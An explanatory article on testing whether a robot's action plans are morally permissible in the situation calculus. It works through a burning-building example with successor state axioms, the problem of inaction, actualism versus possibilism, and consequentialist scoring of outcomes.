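# Testing whether a plan is morally permissible in the situation calculus

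## The situation calculus and the question of permissibility

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing actions and what they change. John McCarthy introduced it in 1963, and artificial intelligence researchers have used it since then to work out what will be true after a robot or program carries out a series of steps. In the past two decades, a few of them have also asked whether an agent's plan, meaning a finite sequence of actions, is permissible under a stated moral principle, and whether a machine can derive the answer from axioms.

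Limarga, Song and colleagues (2024) use a small example in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*. A fire has started on the top floor of a building full of employees, and only one robot is there to help. It can extinguish the fire (extg), evacuate the employees (evac) or call the fire department (call), and it can perform these actions in sequence. They assume that the employees get hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately, and that the damage to the building grows as long as the fire burns.

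### Why the question is about plans

Permissibility should be judged for a whole sequence of actions, because the effects of an action can depend on when it is performed. The plans [evac, extg] and [extg, evac] contain the same two actions in different orders. In the first, everybody is already outside when the robot extinguishes the fire, so extinguishing it does only good. In the second, people get hurt while the robot is working on the fire. A single judgment of extg would therefore be wrong for one of the plans.

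Another reason to look beyond the single act is that some moral principles depend on what else the agent could have done. Limarga and colleagues complain that recent work in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral principles into automated decision-making, mostly ignores these alternatives and evaluates actions in isolation. Utilitarianism, for example, asks for the greatest good, and nobody can tell whether a plan does the most good without other plans to compare it with. Limarga and colleagues therefore start from a set of candidate plans (they call them "admissible"), all of which the agent can carry out, and treat a moral principle as a function that picks out the permissible ones. The drawback is that a verdict can depend on the set, since adding a better plan may make a previously permissible one impermissible.

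### Permissible, obligatory, possible

A plan is possible if the agent can carry out every step. Possibility has no moral content, so the robot may well be able to shut the employees in, whether or not that is permissible. A plan is permissible if the principle in force does not rule it out, and something is obligatory if the principle rules out every alternative.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, defines permission and prohibition in terms of obligation. Claßen and Delgrande (2020) give the standard definitions in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*. If Oφ means "it ought to be that φ", then permission is Pφ = ¬O¬φ and prohibition is Fφ = ¬Pφ. So φ is permissible when its negation is not obligatory, and forbidden when it is not permissible.

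For a set of plans, this means an action is obligatory when every permissible plan contains it. Suppose a principle permits exactly two plans, [evac, extg] and [evac, extg, call]. Then the robot must evacuate the employees and extinguish the fire, but calling the fire department is optional.

Limarga and colleagues allow for a moral principle that permits no plan. A planning program normally recommends at least one plan that reaches the goal, but a moral check may reject every candidate. Standard deontic logic excludes that outcome because one of its axioms makes whatever is obligatory also permissible. If no plan is permissible, every action is trivially part of "every permissible plan", so every action is obligatory and none is permissible. A modeller who lets a principle reject all the candidates therefore departs from standard deontic logic, and someone must still decide how the robot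 responds to the fire.

### Consequentialism and deontology

Consequentialism, of which utilitarianism is the best-known form, judges actions solely by their consequences. Encoding it requires only a description of the state in which the plan ends and a way of grading that state, either by a number for its moral value or by a list of the harms it contains. Two plans that end in exactly the same state must therefore receive the same verdict, however differently the agent behaved along the way. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), calls consequentialism a popular choice among machine ethics researchers, and possibly the most popular.

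Deontology judges an action by whether it conforms to the duties that apply to the agent. Some of these duties attach to a particular agent, as a parent has duties towards their own child that they do not have towards other children. Others concern the rights of the people whom the action affects. For an encoding, the important point is that a duty can concern the doing itself. Take the rule that the robot must never shut a door on somebody who is trying to get out. If the robot shuts the door and then opens it again, the door ends up as it began, and the robot has still broken the rule. To detect this, the encoding needs a record of what the agent did as well as a description of the result. (Virtue ethics, the third large family, asks about an agent's character, and the encodings discussed here leave it aside.)

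### Actions, fluents and situations

The situation calculus supplies both the record and the description. It is a dialect of first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", with a few second-order additions. Its formulas refer to three sorts of thing: actions, situations, and objects (everything else).

An action is a term such as evac, or open(d) for opening door d. A fluent is a fact or quantity that actions can change, and its last argument is always a situation, so Open(d, s) means that door d is open in situation s. The constant S₀ stands for the initial situation, in which nobody has yet done anything. The function do(a, s) gives the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. Longer histories come from nesting:

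do(evac, do(open(d), S₀))

One reads this from the inside out, so the robot first opens the door and then evacuates the employees. For a plan π = [a₁, …, aₖ], do(π, S₀) abbreviates the nested expression.

A situation is a history, the sequence of actions performed since the start. Ray Reiter, who gave the calculus its modern form, wrote of the situation in *The Ontological Approach of Situation Calculus and GOLOG* (1997), a contribution to the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change*, "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history." A state is the set of facts true in a situation. If door d is closed in the initial situation, S₀, and a robot opens it and closes it again, the state is the same as the initial state, provided nothing else has changed. But the situation is now do(close(d), do(open(d), S₀)), which is different from S₀.

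An axiom enforces this:

do(a₁, s₁) = do(a₂, s₂) → a₁ = a₂ ∧ s₁ = s₂

Two situations are identical only if the same last action led to them from the same earlier situation. This axiom would be false of states, because different actions often lead to the same state. The textbook chapter *Planning with Individuals and Relations* adds that some states have no corresponding situation. For example, if a door starts unlocked and none of the available actions can lock it, no sequence of actions leads to a state in which it is locked.

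Two more axioms define the history relation, written ⊏, which holds between a situation and any longer situation that continues it:

¬(s ⊏ S₀)

s ⊏ do(a, s′) ↔ s ⊑ s′

Nothing comes before the initial situation, and the predecessors of do(a, s′) are s′ and all of its predecessors. (The sign ⊑ means "⊏ or equal".) This relation lets a formula refer to every earlier stage of a plan, which is necessary for expressing a duty about conduct. A consequentialist principle can be expressed without the relation, by referring only to the final state.

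It remains to separate the histories that could happen from those that could not. The predicate Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in situation s, and the modeller writes one precondition axiom for each action. For the door, two will do:

Poss(open(d), s) ↔ ¬Open(d, s)

Poss(close(d), s) ↔ Open(d, s)

A situation is executable if every action in its history was possible at the moment when the agent performed it:

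executable(s) ≝ (∀a, s′). do(a, s′) ⊑ s → Poss(a, s′)

If the door starts closed, [open(d), close(d)] is executable but [open(d), open(d)] is not, because the door is already open when the second action is due. The term do(open(d), do(open(d), S₀)) is still well formed, so the executability condition is needed to exclude such impossible histories from the candidate plans. Claßen and Delgrande, however, omit preconditions altogether for simplicity.

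### The frame problem, and a door

So far nothing connects the door's being open in one situation with its being open in the next. We need more than effect axioms stating that opening the door makes it open and closing it makes it closed. Suppose that the robot opens the door and then calls the fire department. By common sense, the door is still open, but this doesn't follow from the two axioms, because neither concerns telephone calls.

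The frame problem is how to express everything that an action leaves unchanged without listing it case by case. The brute-force solution is to write a separate axiom for each pair of an action and a fluent that the action does not affect. A domain with 50 actions and 40 fluents has 2,000 action-fluent pairs, and nearly all of them would need an axiom because most actions leave most fluents unchanged.

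Reiter's answer is a single successor state axiom for each fluent. For the door it reads:

Open(d, do(a, s)) ↔ a = open(d) ∨ (Open(d, s) ∧ a ≠ close(d))

The door is open after action a if and only if a was the opening of that door, or the door was open already and a was not the closing of it. Put call in place of a. The first alternative fails. The second reduces to Open(d, s), because calling is not closing, and so the door is open after the call exactly if it was open before. No axiom about doors and telephones was necessary. (The theory does need axioms to the effect that differently named actions are different actions. Otherwise call and close(d) might turn out to be one and the same.)

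The general form for a fluent F is

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

where γ⁺ collects all the conditions under which an action makes F true and γ⁻ all the conditions under which an action makes F false. The 2,000 axioms shrink to 40.

The saving depends on the modeller having listed all the ways in which the fluent can change, which is what the "if and only if" asserts. Suppose that the water from putting out the fire warps the door and jams it shut, and that the modeller forgot this. The logic will then prove, with no sign of an error, that the door is still open. This would be a bug in ordinary planning too, but in a moral check it can mean that every principle applied later misses a harm, because the principles cover only effects that the axioms contain.

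A basic action theory consists of successor state axioms, precondition axioms, unique names axioms for actions, foundational axioms about situations, and a description of the initial situation, none of which has any moral content yet.

### From McCarthy to selection rules

In the version of the situation calculus that McCarthy and Patrick Hayes published in 1969, a situation was the complete state of the universe at an instant. Reiter published his solution to the frame problem in 1991, and the calculus that he and his colleagues developed around it treats a situation as a history, meaning a sequence of actions. Soutchanski (2025) still teaches this version in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, using a few of Reiter's own slides.

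Obligations were added later and raised their own frame problem. If a robot has a duty to keep the exit clear, the theory must determine whether it still has that duty after calling the fire department. Demolombe and Herzig (2004), in *Obligation Change in Dependence Logic and Situation Calculus*, handled this much as Reiter had handled doors. They considered only obligations of a simple form and assumed a complete account of the actions and circumstances that can change an obligation, so an obligation persists unless one of these changes it. Claßen and Delgrande observe that earlier work in this line attached obligations to states of affairs, such as a car's being in an intersection while the light is green, whereas their own constraints apply to actions.

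A group of researchers in Sydney then turned to moral principles themselves. In *Non-monotonic Reasoning for Machine Ethics with Situation Calculus*, Limarga, Pagnucco and colleagues (2020) built a consequentialist and a deontological model in answer set programming, a technique in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy a list of rules. The two models gave different recommendations when tested on driving and social-robot scenarios. Pagnucco, Rajaratnam and colleagues (2021) added an account of what the agent knows in *Epistemic reasoning for machine ethics with situation calculus*. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023), a paper from outside the group, summarises that work as expressing both kinds of principle through "desirable" states, an approach that suits consequences more naturally than duties. The 2024 paper with the burning building leaves duties aside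 and writes five consequentialist principles as rules for selecting among candidate plans.

Zhong and colleagues describe logic-based methods as prevalent, and 25 of the 52 entries in their table of decision methods are logic-based. The survey lists only two of those 25, the Sydney papers of 2020 and 2021, as applications of the situation calculus. The rest use other tools, including the event calculus, which reasons about events along a timeline, and agent architectures built on beliefs, desires and intentions. These numbers call for some caution because the survey is meant to be representative rather than exhaustive. The proportions partly reflect what Zhong and colleagues chose to include, and three of the four also wrote the Sydney papers.

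However, they also see weaknesses in their own approach. They consider logical encodings transparent because one can trace a verdict back to the axioms behind it. But they report that nearly half of the top-down work they examined, which starts from a stated moral theory and does not learn from examples, includes no evaluation. They also see a serious hurdle in having to write every relevant piece of information into the formal description by hand.

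## Describing the domain and fixing the alternative plans

We need a basic action theory of the burning building before we can test the robot's plans against any principle. The theory below simplifies the example of Limarga and colleagues: damage is either present or absent instead of growing with time, the robot does not set off a fire alarm when it calls the fire department, and nobody comes to help after the call.

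### The axioms

Five fluents describe the building. Inside(s) means that the employees are inside, Fire(s) that the fire is burning, Injured(s) that employees have suffered injuries, Damaged(s) that the building has suffered damage, and Called(s) that the robot has called the fire department. The initial situation is:

Inside(S₀) ∧ Fire(S₀) ∧ ¬Injured(S₀) ∧ ¬Damaged(S₀) ∧ ¬Called(S₀)

There is one precondition axiom for each action:

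Poss(evac, s) ↔ Inside(s)

Poss(extg, s) ↔ Fire(s)

Poss(call, s) ↔ ¬Called(s)

And there is one successor state axiom for each fluent:

Inside(do(a, s)) ↔ Inside(s) ∧ a ≠ evac

Fire(do(a, s)) ↔ Fire(s) ∧ a ≠ extg

Called(do(a, s)) ↔ a = call ∨ Called(s)

Injured(do(a, s)) ↔ (Inside(s) ∧ Fire(s) ∧ a ≠ evac) ∨ Injured(s)

Damaged(do(a, s)) ↔ (Fire(s) ∧ a ≠ extg) ∨ Damaged(s)

Each action is possible only once. Nobody goes back into the building after evac, the fire does not start again after extg, and Called stays true after call.

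In the plan [evac, extg], the robot first performs evac in S₀. Nobody gets hurt, because the first half of the axiom for Injured is false when the action is evac, and the second half is false because nobody was hurt before. By the axiom for Damaged, the building becomes damaged, because the fire is burning and evac is not extg. The robot then performs extg, which puts out the fire. The employees are already outside, so there is still no injury, but the damage remains.

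The axioms for Injured and Damaged refer to the situation in which the action begins, so [extg] ends in injury even though it puts the fire out.

### Fifteen plans

Three actions that can each be performed once give three one-step plans, six two-step plans and six three-step plans. The first action determines both injury and damage.

| First action | Plans | Injury | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| evac | [evac], [evac, extg], [evac, call], [evac, extg, call], [evac, call, extg] | no | yes |
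| extg | [extg], [extg, evac], [extg, call], [extg, evac, call], [extg, call, evac] | yes | no |
| call | [call], [call, evac], [call, extg], [call, evac, extg], [call, extg, evac] | yes | yes |

The fire is out at the end if and only if the plan contains extg. Eleven of the fifteen plans contain it. The four that leave the fire burning are [evac], [call], [evac, call] and [call, evac].

None of the fifteen plans avoids both injury and damage. That makes the example useful for comparing moral principles, because each principle has to rank the two harms, treat them as equal, or reject every plan.

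### The problem of inaction

The table leaves out the empty plan, in which the robot does nothing. This plan is executable, since it contains no action that could be impossible, and it ends where it began, in S₀. In S₀ the building is on fire and everybody is inside, but nobody is hurt and the building is undamaged. The empty plan therefore has a better outcome than all fifteen plans when injury and damage are considered together.

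This is wrong as a description of a fire because the axioms let a fluent change only when somebody performs an action. In *Time, Concurrency, and Processes*, a chapter of his 2001 textbook, Reiter concedes that actions in the basic calculus occur "sequentially, and atemporally". Without actions, no time passes and the fire does no harm. A moral check based on this theory could lead the robot to stand still, and any principle that compares a plan with doing nothing would use a false baseline.

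One repair is to add an action, wait, that is always possible, and leave the other axioms unchanged. The axiom for Injured makes an exception only for evac and the axiom for Damaged only for extg, so waiting in a burning building leads to injury and damage. The fire also continues. The modeller then drops the empty plan from the candidates and uses the plan [wait] to represent inaction.

Versions of the calculus with explicit time already contain actions of this kind. As *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains, each action there includes the time at which it happens, and a situation starts at the time of its last action. Fluents still change only when an action occurs, so Soutchanski introduced wait(t), which waits until time t. *cc-Golog*, a language for controlling robots, has an action waitFor(φ), which moves time forward to the earliest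 point at which the condition φ holds. This action is possible only if such a point exists, so a robot could not use it to wait for a fire to go out if the fire never would.

The second repair is to include events that the robot doesn't cause. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, use a planning formalism with exogenous actions, which are events that occur at set times if their preconditions hold. They model the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The tram advances at times 1 and 2, first onto a track and then into whoever is there. If the bystander's plan is too short, the paper extends it with empty actions until the last event is over. A bystander who does nothing therefore has a plan made up only of empty actions, and the five people die.

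Carrying this over to the fire takes some care, because a single event, burn, at time 1 gives the wrong result. If the fire is still burning, burn damages the building and injures anybody inside. But in this formalism the agent acts first and the events due at that time follow, so the plan [extg] would put the fire out before burn could do anything. The robot would have saved both the building and the people, which contradicts the assumption that people get hurt unless the robot evacuates them immediately.

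Two events at time 1 solve the problem. The smoke event injures anyone still inside, even if the fire is out, and the burn event damages the building if the fire is still burning. With these events, all fifteen plans have the results in the table, and the empty plan ends in injury and damage.

Which repair is better depends on the domain. Events require a timetable, and as the first attempt shows, a small mistake in the order can make a harmful plan look perfect. But every plan then runs to the end of the timetable, so a plan can't avoid a later harm by being short. Events also fit the situation calculus: Reiter's 1997 contribution to the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* lists "natural actions" such as falling objects and bus schedules among its extensions. In some versions, such as that of *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012), exogenous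 events can happen at any time, even while the agent is still planning. A plan then no longer has the single final state that a principle grading final states requires.

In the simplified fire example, the fifteen plans can be compared fairly even though they differ in length. Adding wait to the end of any of them changes no fluent, because the first action has already settled injury and damage. If damage grew with time, as it does in the original example, [evac] would look too good because it ends before the fire has done all its damage.

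### Whole plans and single steps

Lindner and colleagues give another reason, besides the order of the actions, to judge plans as wholes. Under utilitarianism, an agent that had to justify every action on its own could never accept a temporary loss, even one necessary for a much greater gain later.

If the exit is jammed, the robot has to smash it before it can lead anybody out. Smashing a door is just damage by itself, but as the first step of [smash, evac] it saves the employees. The original three actions are an even clearer example, because each of them, performed first, leads to a state with a harm that was absent in S₀. A rule against any step that makes things worse than they were just before would forbid all three, and the robot would again do nothing.

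Judging the whole plan has a cost of its own, since a harm in the middle can disappear by the end. Lindner and colleagues value a plan by its final state, and their do-no-harm principle accepts a plan that causes harm and heals it later. A modeller who objects to this can add special facts that become true when a harm occurs and stay true forever. In the fire theory Injured already behaves like this, because no action makes it false. But give the robot a first-aid action, treat, that does make it false, and [extg, treat] will end in a state with no injury, as if nobody had been hurt. The modeller would then need a second fluent, such as EverInjured, to preserve the record. (Which step of the plan caused the injury is another matter, and one has to delete actions from the plan to find out.)

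A test can judge single actions and still look ahead. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) counts an action as permissible only if all its "potential branches of future development" are acceptable. If the robot's own later choices counted among the branches, evac could fail the test, even as the first step of a good plan, merely because the robot might afterwards leave the fire burning. That seems too strict for an agent that will in fact finish the plan, but it is much less clear whether it is too strict for one that won't.

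### Professor Procrastinate

In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) discuss an agent of this sort, Professor Procrastinate, whom Holly Smith introduced in 1978. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the professor is asked to review a paper that a graduate student will soon present as a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will find a mediocre reviewer and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no offer. The question is whether she should agree, given that she is able to write the review but would not do it if she agreed.

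Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists say she should decline, because what would actually happen if she declined is better than what would happen if she agreed.

The robot can face the same problem. Suppose the fire will spread to a hospital next door unless the robot puts it out, and the robot's controller will send it back to its charging station as soon as the building is empty. The best plan is [evac, extg], the second best is [extg], which hurts some employees but saves the hospital, and the worst is [evac]. If the robot starts with evac, it will be sent back before it can put out the fire, so it will carry out only [evac]. Judging [evac, extg] permissible therefore doesn't settle whether the robot may start it.

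Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they accept both that the professor ought to say no and that she ought to say yes and then write. They reach the two judgments by comparing different sets of options. Declining is best among the things she can do at this moment, while agreeing and then writing is best among whole courses of action. A passage from their article, quoted in the blog post *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), shows that they treat evaluating options and selecting the right set as separate matters.

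She cannot do both, which looks like a contradiction. Their answer, which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces, is that her duty to say no depends on the fact that she would not write. If she did say yes and write, that duty would not apply, and she would have left no duty undone.

In deontic logic, if somebody ought to do A and B, it normally follows that they ought to do A. Jackson and Pargetter have to deny this principle, since on their view the professor ought to agree and write, but it is false that she ought to agree. Defining an action as obligatory when every permissible plan contains it relies on the same inference. If [evac, extg] were the only permissible plan, evac would be obligatory, even for the robot that is about to go and charge its battery.

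A better reply, and I think the most useful one for a plan checker, is to ask what the agent can still choose. Smith distinguished two kinds of ability. In the first, which is very close to executability in the situation calculus, an agent can perform a sequence if she can perform the first act, would then be able to perform the second, and so on to the end. In the second, she can perform a later act only if she would perform it if she now wanted to. Douglas Portmore has developed the second idea into securitism, which holds that an agent's options are, roughly, the courses of action she would carry out if she now formed the right intentions and had permissible attitudes.

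On this view, the professor's options depend on why she would fail to write the review. If she would not write it whatever she resolved today, agreeing and writing is not among her options, and she should decline. If she would write it once she firmly decided to, it is among her options, and her actual plan to make a false promise does not excuse her. Similarly, [evac, extg] should be a candidate if the robot would follow it to the end once it had adopted it, whatever the robot would have done by default, but not if the controller overrides whatever plan the robot adopts.

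The override is easy to encode, because the modeller can treat it as a limit on what is possible:

Poss(extg, s) ↔ Fire(s) ∧ Inside(s)

Now the robot can extinguish the fire only while people are still inside. The plan [evac, extg] is no longer executable, which rules it out before any moral principle is applied.

*Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought* (2015) raises two objections to securitism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that the view lets agents escape obligations because of their own bad dispositions. This complaint is serious for the professor, whom we want to blame, but less serious for the robot, because the check has to find the best plan for the machine as it is, and the faulty controller is as much a fact about the situation as a jammed door. The people who built the controller had other options, and we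 can judge them separately.

Even a possibilist could agree about what the check should recommend. Fred Feldman, who defends possibilism, distinguishes between what somebody ought to do and what an adviser ought to tell them. In his example, hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what he is told, so one should not tell him to turn right. A program that passes its verdicts to a separate controller is in much the same position as the adviser.

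### Horizon and goal

The alternative plans must be executable, but if the robot can wait any number of times, infinitely many plans are executable. The modeller therefore also needs a horizon, a limit on how far ahead the plans extend. If every plan has exactly three steps and the robot may wait at any of them, there are 34 executable plans, of which seven begin with evac, seven with extg, seven with call and thirteen with wait.

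A horizon that is too short can exclude good plans or cut off bad consequences. With a horizon of one step, no candidate both evacuates the employees and puts out the fire, so it seems that the building must burn if everybody is to get out unhurt. A horizon of two steps allows [evac, extg], which does both. Bad consequences are cut off when they happen after the horizon. If the roof falls in once the fire has burned for four steps, a check that stops after three will evaluate [evac, wait, wait] as though the roof had held.

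Possibilists in ethics use the longest possible horizon, since they look for the best series of acts over the rest of the agent's life. Nobody can write out such a series for a robot. Lindner and colleagues let each plan run at least until the last scheduled event, which is a sensible minimum if the modeller has scheduled every event that matters. In the simplified fire, three steps are enough for every combination of the robot's actions, and no further injury or damage can occur after the first step.

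The goal condition removes further plans. Limarga and colleagues require every admissible plan to reach "an assumed ethically permissible goal". They do not say what the goal is in the fire example. It can't be that the fire is out or that the building is empty, because the plans they later permit include both [evac] and [extg].

The choice of goal greatly affects which plans remain as alternatives. If the goal is to put the fire out, eleven of the fifteen plans remain. If the building must also be empty, eight remain. If the goal is an undamaged building, only the five plans that begin with extg remain, and all of them injure people, although [evac] would have prevented the injuries. The three harm-based principles of Limarga and colleagues excuse a harm that every admissible plan contains, so an owner who cared only about the building could get the injuries excused by making an undamaged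 building the goal.

The goal's permissibility is assumed, so somebody has to decide that the goal is permissible before the formal check begins. The check can't correct a mistaken decision, because the plans that would reveal the mistake are no longer in the set.

Lindner and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty. They too define a plan as a sequence that reaches the goal, but their utilitarian principle compares its final state with all reachable states, including those in which the goal fails. In their model of the trolley problem, the goal is that the five people survive, and the bystander can reach it only by diverting the tram. If only goal-reaching plans counted as alternatives, every alternative would kill the one man on the other track, and pulling the lever would be permissible because no alternative would be better. Because they also count the state that results from doing nothing,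 the principle compares one death with five. An earlier version of the paper describes comparing a plan with "alternative plans reaching the same goal", which would have excluded the comparison with doing nothing.

For the fire, the safest course is to impose no goal. The candidates are then the fifteen plans in the table, plus [wait] when a principle requires a comparison with inaction. The value of the final state then reflects whether it matters that the fire is out or that the building is empty.

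## Putting a value on outcomes

Once the candidate plans are fixed, applying a consequentialist principle requires a way to grade their final states. Limarga and colleagues use both a goodness function, which gives each state a number for its moral value, and a list of harmful sentences, which the modeller regards as describing harms. A plan contains a harm if any sentence on the list is true in its final state.

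### A number or a list

A goodness function puts every state on a single scale, so the modeller has to decide how much damage is as bad as one injury. With the list, the modeller only marks Injured and Damaged as harmful and never has to compare them. Limarga and colleagues count this as an advantage, because they find a total ordering of states "not always intuitive". But the list gives no reason to prefer a plan that ends in damage to one that ends in injury.

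Both devices need care in a logical language. Limarga and colleagues write goodness(state(s)), with the state as the argument, so two plans that end in the same state get the same number. The expression harmful(φ) is more awkward, because a first-order predicate applies to objects and φ is a sentence. The modeller must either give each harmful sentence a name or keep the list outside the theory and check its items one by one.

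Harms expressed as negations can also be missed. Limarga and colleagues test whether a harmful sentence follows from the state, which contains only the fluents that are true. If the harm is that nobody has called the fire department, ¬Called, the test will miss it, because a set of true fluents doesn't entail that any fluent is false. To detect the harm, the modeller must add that every fluent missing from the set is false.

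### The greatest good of the greatest number

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) introduces utilitarianism with Jeremy Bentham's 1776 formula, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". Read literally, the formula means maximizing both total happiness and the number of people who benefit. A plan that gives one employee a benefit of 10 produces a greater total than a plan that gives three employees a benefit of 3 each, but the second plan benefits more people. Berreby and colleagues use the total benefit.

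Even the total is hard to write down. What we want is

goodness(s) = Σₚ welfare(p, s)

where p ranges over everybody. First-order logic has no such operator. Its function symbols take a fixed number of arguments, so it can add Ann's welfare to Bob's, but it has no term for the sum over all the people there are, however many that may be. Its quantifiers do range over everybody, but they produce truth values and not numbers. One can assert that at least three employees are injured by asserting that three different injured employees exist, and this takes a new formula for each number. Second-order logic can define the sum, at the price of much harder automated reasoning.

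Limarga and colleagues avoid the problem by not specifying how the goodness function calculates goodness. They discuss Aggregationism, the view that general welfare is the sum of individual welfare. Their formal version requires only that a principle which permits a plan also permits every candidate with at least as much goodness. This requirement doesn't refer to individuals, so a goodness function that counted only the building owner's welfare would satisfy it.

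One way around this is to give the theory a finite list of persons and an axiom that nobody else exists, so that the sum becomes an ordinary addition with one term per person. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) uses a restriction of this kind to study lies told to protect somebody. Its language looks first-order but contains only finitely many names, so it can express no more than propositional logic can.

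Answer set programming also works over finite sets of facts, and it has a sum operator. Berreby and colleagues use it to weigh each event by multiplying three numbers: how many people the event affects, how much their group counts, and how important the value at stake is. They subtract the total for the bad effects from the total for the good ones. The modeller supplies all three numbers and can make a child count for more than an adult, so everybody counts equally only if the modeller gives every group the same weight.

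In a medical example from Berreby and colleagues, the best treatment depends on what counts as good. A doctor can give 100 patients one of three treatments. With Alpha 15 recover and 20 die, with Beta 30 recover and 25 die, and with Gamma 50 recover and 30 die. Thirty of Gamma's recoveries depend on organs from the patients who died. If each recovery counts as +1 and each death as −1, the totals are −5, 5 and 20, and Gamma is best. If the good is instead defined as respect for the right to life, an event that affects people without violating that right is good, so patients whose condition stays the same also count in a treatment's favour. With the same patients, weights and method of adding, the totals become 60, 50 and 40, and Alpha is best.

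The other way round the missing sum is a numerical fluent that each action updates. Suppose that twelve employees are in the building, and let hurt(s) be the number of them who have suffered injuries, with hurt(S₀) = 0. First we abbreviate the condition under which an action leads to new injuries:

New(a, s) ≝ Inside(s) ∧ Fire(s) ∧ ¬Injured(s) ∧ a ≠ evac

The successor state axiom is then:

hurt(do(a, s)) = n ↔ (New(a, s) ∧ n = hurt(s) + 12) ∨ (¬New(a, s) ∧ n = hurt(s))

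If the robot begins with anything but evac, the number of injuries rises from 0 to 12; otherwise it stays at 0. The condition ¬Injured(s) prevents double counting. Without it, the plan [call, extg] would produce 24 injuries among 12 employees, because people are inside the burning building at the start of both actions.

This axiom needs no sum over individuals only because the modeller counted them in advance and wrote in the 12. If the number of people at risk depended on who was in which room, the axiom would have to include that sum, and the original difficulty would return. The fluent also gives the number of injured people without their identities. That is enough for applying a principle based only on totals, but applying one based on how evenly the harm falls would require knowing who was hurt.

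### Scoring the fire

Now we can give the burning building some numbers. Let the penalty be 10 for injury, 3 for damage and 4 for a fire that is still burning:

goodness(s) = −(10i + 3d + 4f)

Here i is 1 if Injured(s) is true and 0 if it is false, and d and f depend on Damaged(s) and Fire(s) in the same way. The initial situation scores −4, because the fire is burning but has not yet done any harm. The fifteen plans fall into five groups:

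| Plans | Penalties for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| [evac, extg], [evac, extg, call], [evac, call, extg] | damage | −3 |
| [evac], [evac, call] | damage, fire | −7 |
| [extg] and the four longer plans that begin with extg | injury | −10 |
| [call, extg], [call, evac, extg], [call, extg, evac] | injury, damage | −13 |
| [call], [call, evac] | injury, damage, fire | −17 |

The penalty for the fire accounts for damage that the theory doesn't represent. Without it, [evac] and [evac, extg] would both have a value of −3, even though [evac] leaves the building burning.

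*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) also defines the value of a plan as the sum of the utilities of all the facts true in its final state. Each fact therefore contributes the same amount whatever else is true. The fire lowers the value by 4 whether the building is empty or full of people. A modeller who thinks a fire is worse with people inside has to add a further penalty for the combination, Inside(s) ∧ Fire(s).

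### The price of an injury

The only harm from [extg] is the injury, and the only harm from [evac, extg] is the damage, so which plan is better depends on which harm is worse. If the injury has a value of −10 and the damage −3, [evac, extg] is better. If the damage has a value of −11 instead, [extg] is better, and the robot should let the employees get hurt to save the building.

The penalty for the fire makes no difference to this pair, since both plans put the fire out, but it matters for [evac]. Suppose that the robot has battery power for only one action and that the penalty for damage is 7. An injury still has a larger penalty than damage, but [evac] now scores −11, for damage and fire together, while [extg] scores −10, for the injury. The fire penalty of 4 therefore makes the plan that injures someone score higher, even though the modeller may have chosen that number with only the building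 in mind.

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object to valuing outcomes with single numbers. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as a death, which they find counterintuitive. Other numbers would only change how many injuries equal a death. As long as the penalties are finite and add up, enough small harms will outweigh a large one.

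Who may set the ratio? Limarga and colleagues ask when it is acceptable to let somebody get injured to avoid severe structural damage, and leave the question open. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, acknowledge that the preferences in such a model may reflect the designer's own morals or those of the surrounding society. They see it as a merit of formal models that one can at least identify where this happens. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to the owners, regulators and affected people who must approve a system before deployment, and expect these groups to disagree.

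In the fire, the employees bear the injuries and the owner bears the damage. An owner who sets the ratio alone is therefore deciding how much harm to other people counts, and a programmer who picks round numbers does the same with less thought. A ratio set by a regulator, or agreed with the employees, is much more legitimate.

However, the parties may only need to agree that hurting the employees is worse than damaging the building. The three plans at the top of the table are best whenever injury is rated worse than damage, whether the ratio is 10 to 3 or 1,000 to 3. Before asking people to negotiate over numbers, a modeller should work out which differences between the numbers would change the result.

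### Safety before property

A modeller can also refuse to trade injury against damage at all. Limarga and colleagues suggest a "hierarchical goodness value", which compares plans on safety first and uses the welfare value only to choose among those that remain. Let safety(s) be −1 if Injured(s) is true and 0 otherwise, and let property(s) be −(3d + 4f). Then:

Better(s₁, s₂) ↔ safety(s₁) > safety(s₂) ∨ (safety(s₁) = safety(s₂) ∧ property(s₁) > property(s₂))

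This is strict priority, also called lexicographic priority because a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties.

Strict priority puts our fifteen plans in exactly the same order as the penalties did, because the greatest possible loss of property has a penalty of 7 and an injury has a penalty of 10. Whenever the total penalty for property losses has a maximum, setting the injury penalty above that maximum gives the same order as strict priority. If property losses could keep growing, they would eventually outweigh an injury penalty of 10, whereas under strict priority they would never outweigh an injury.

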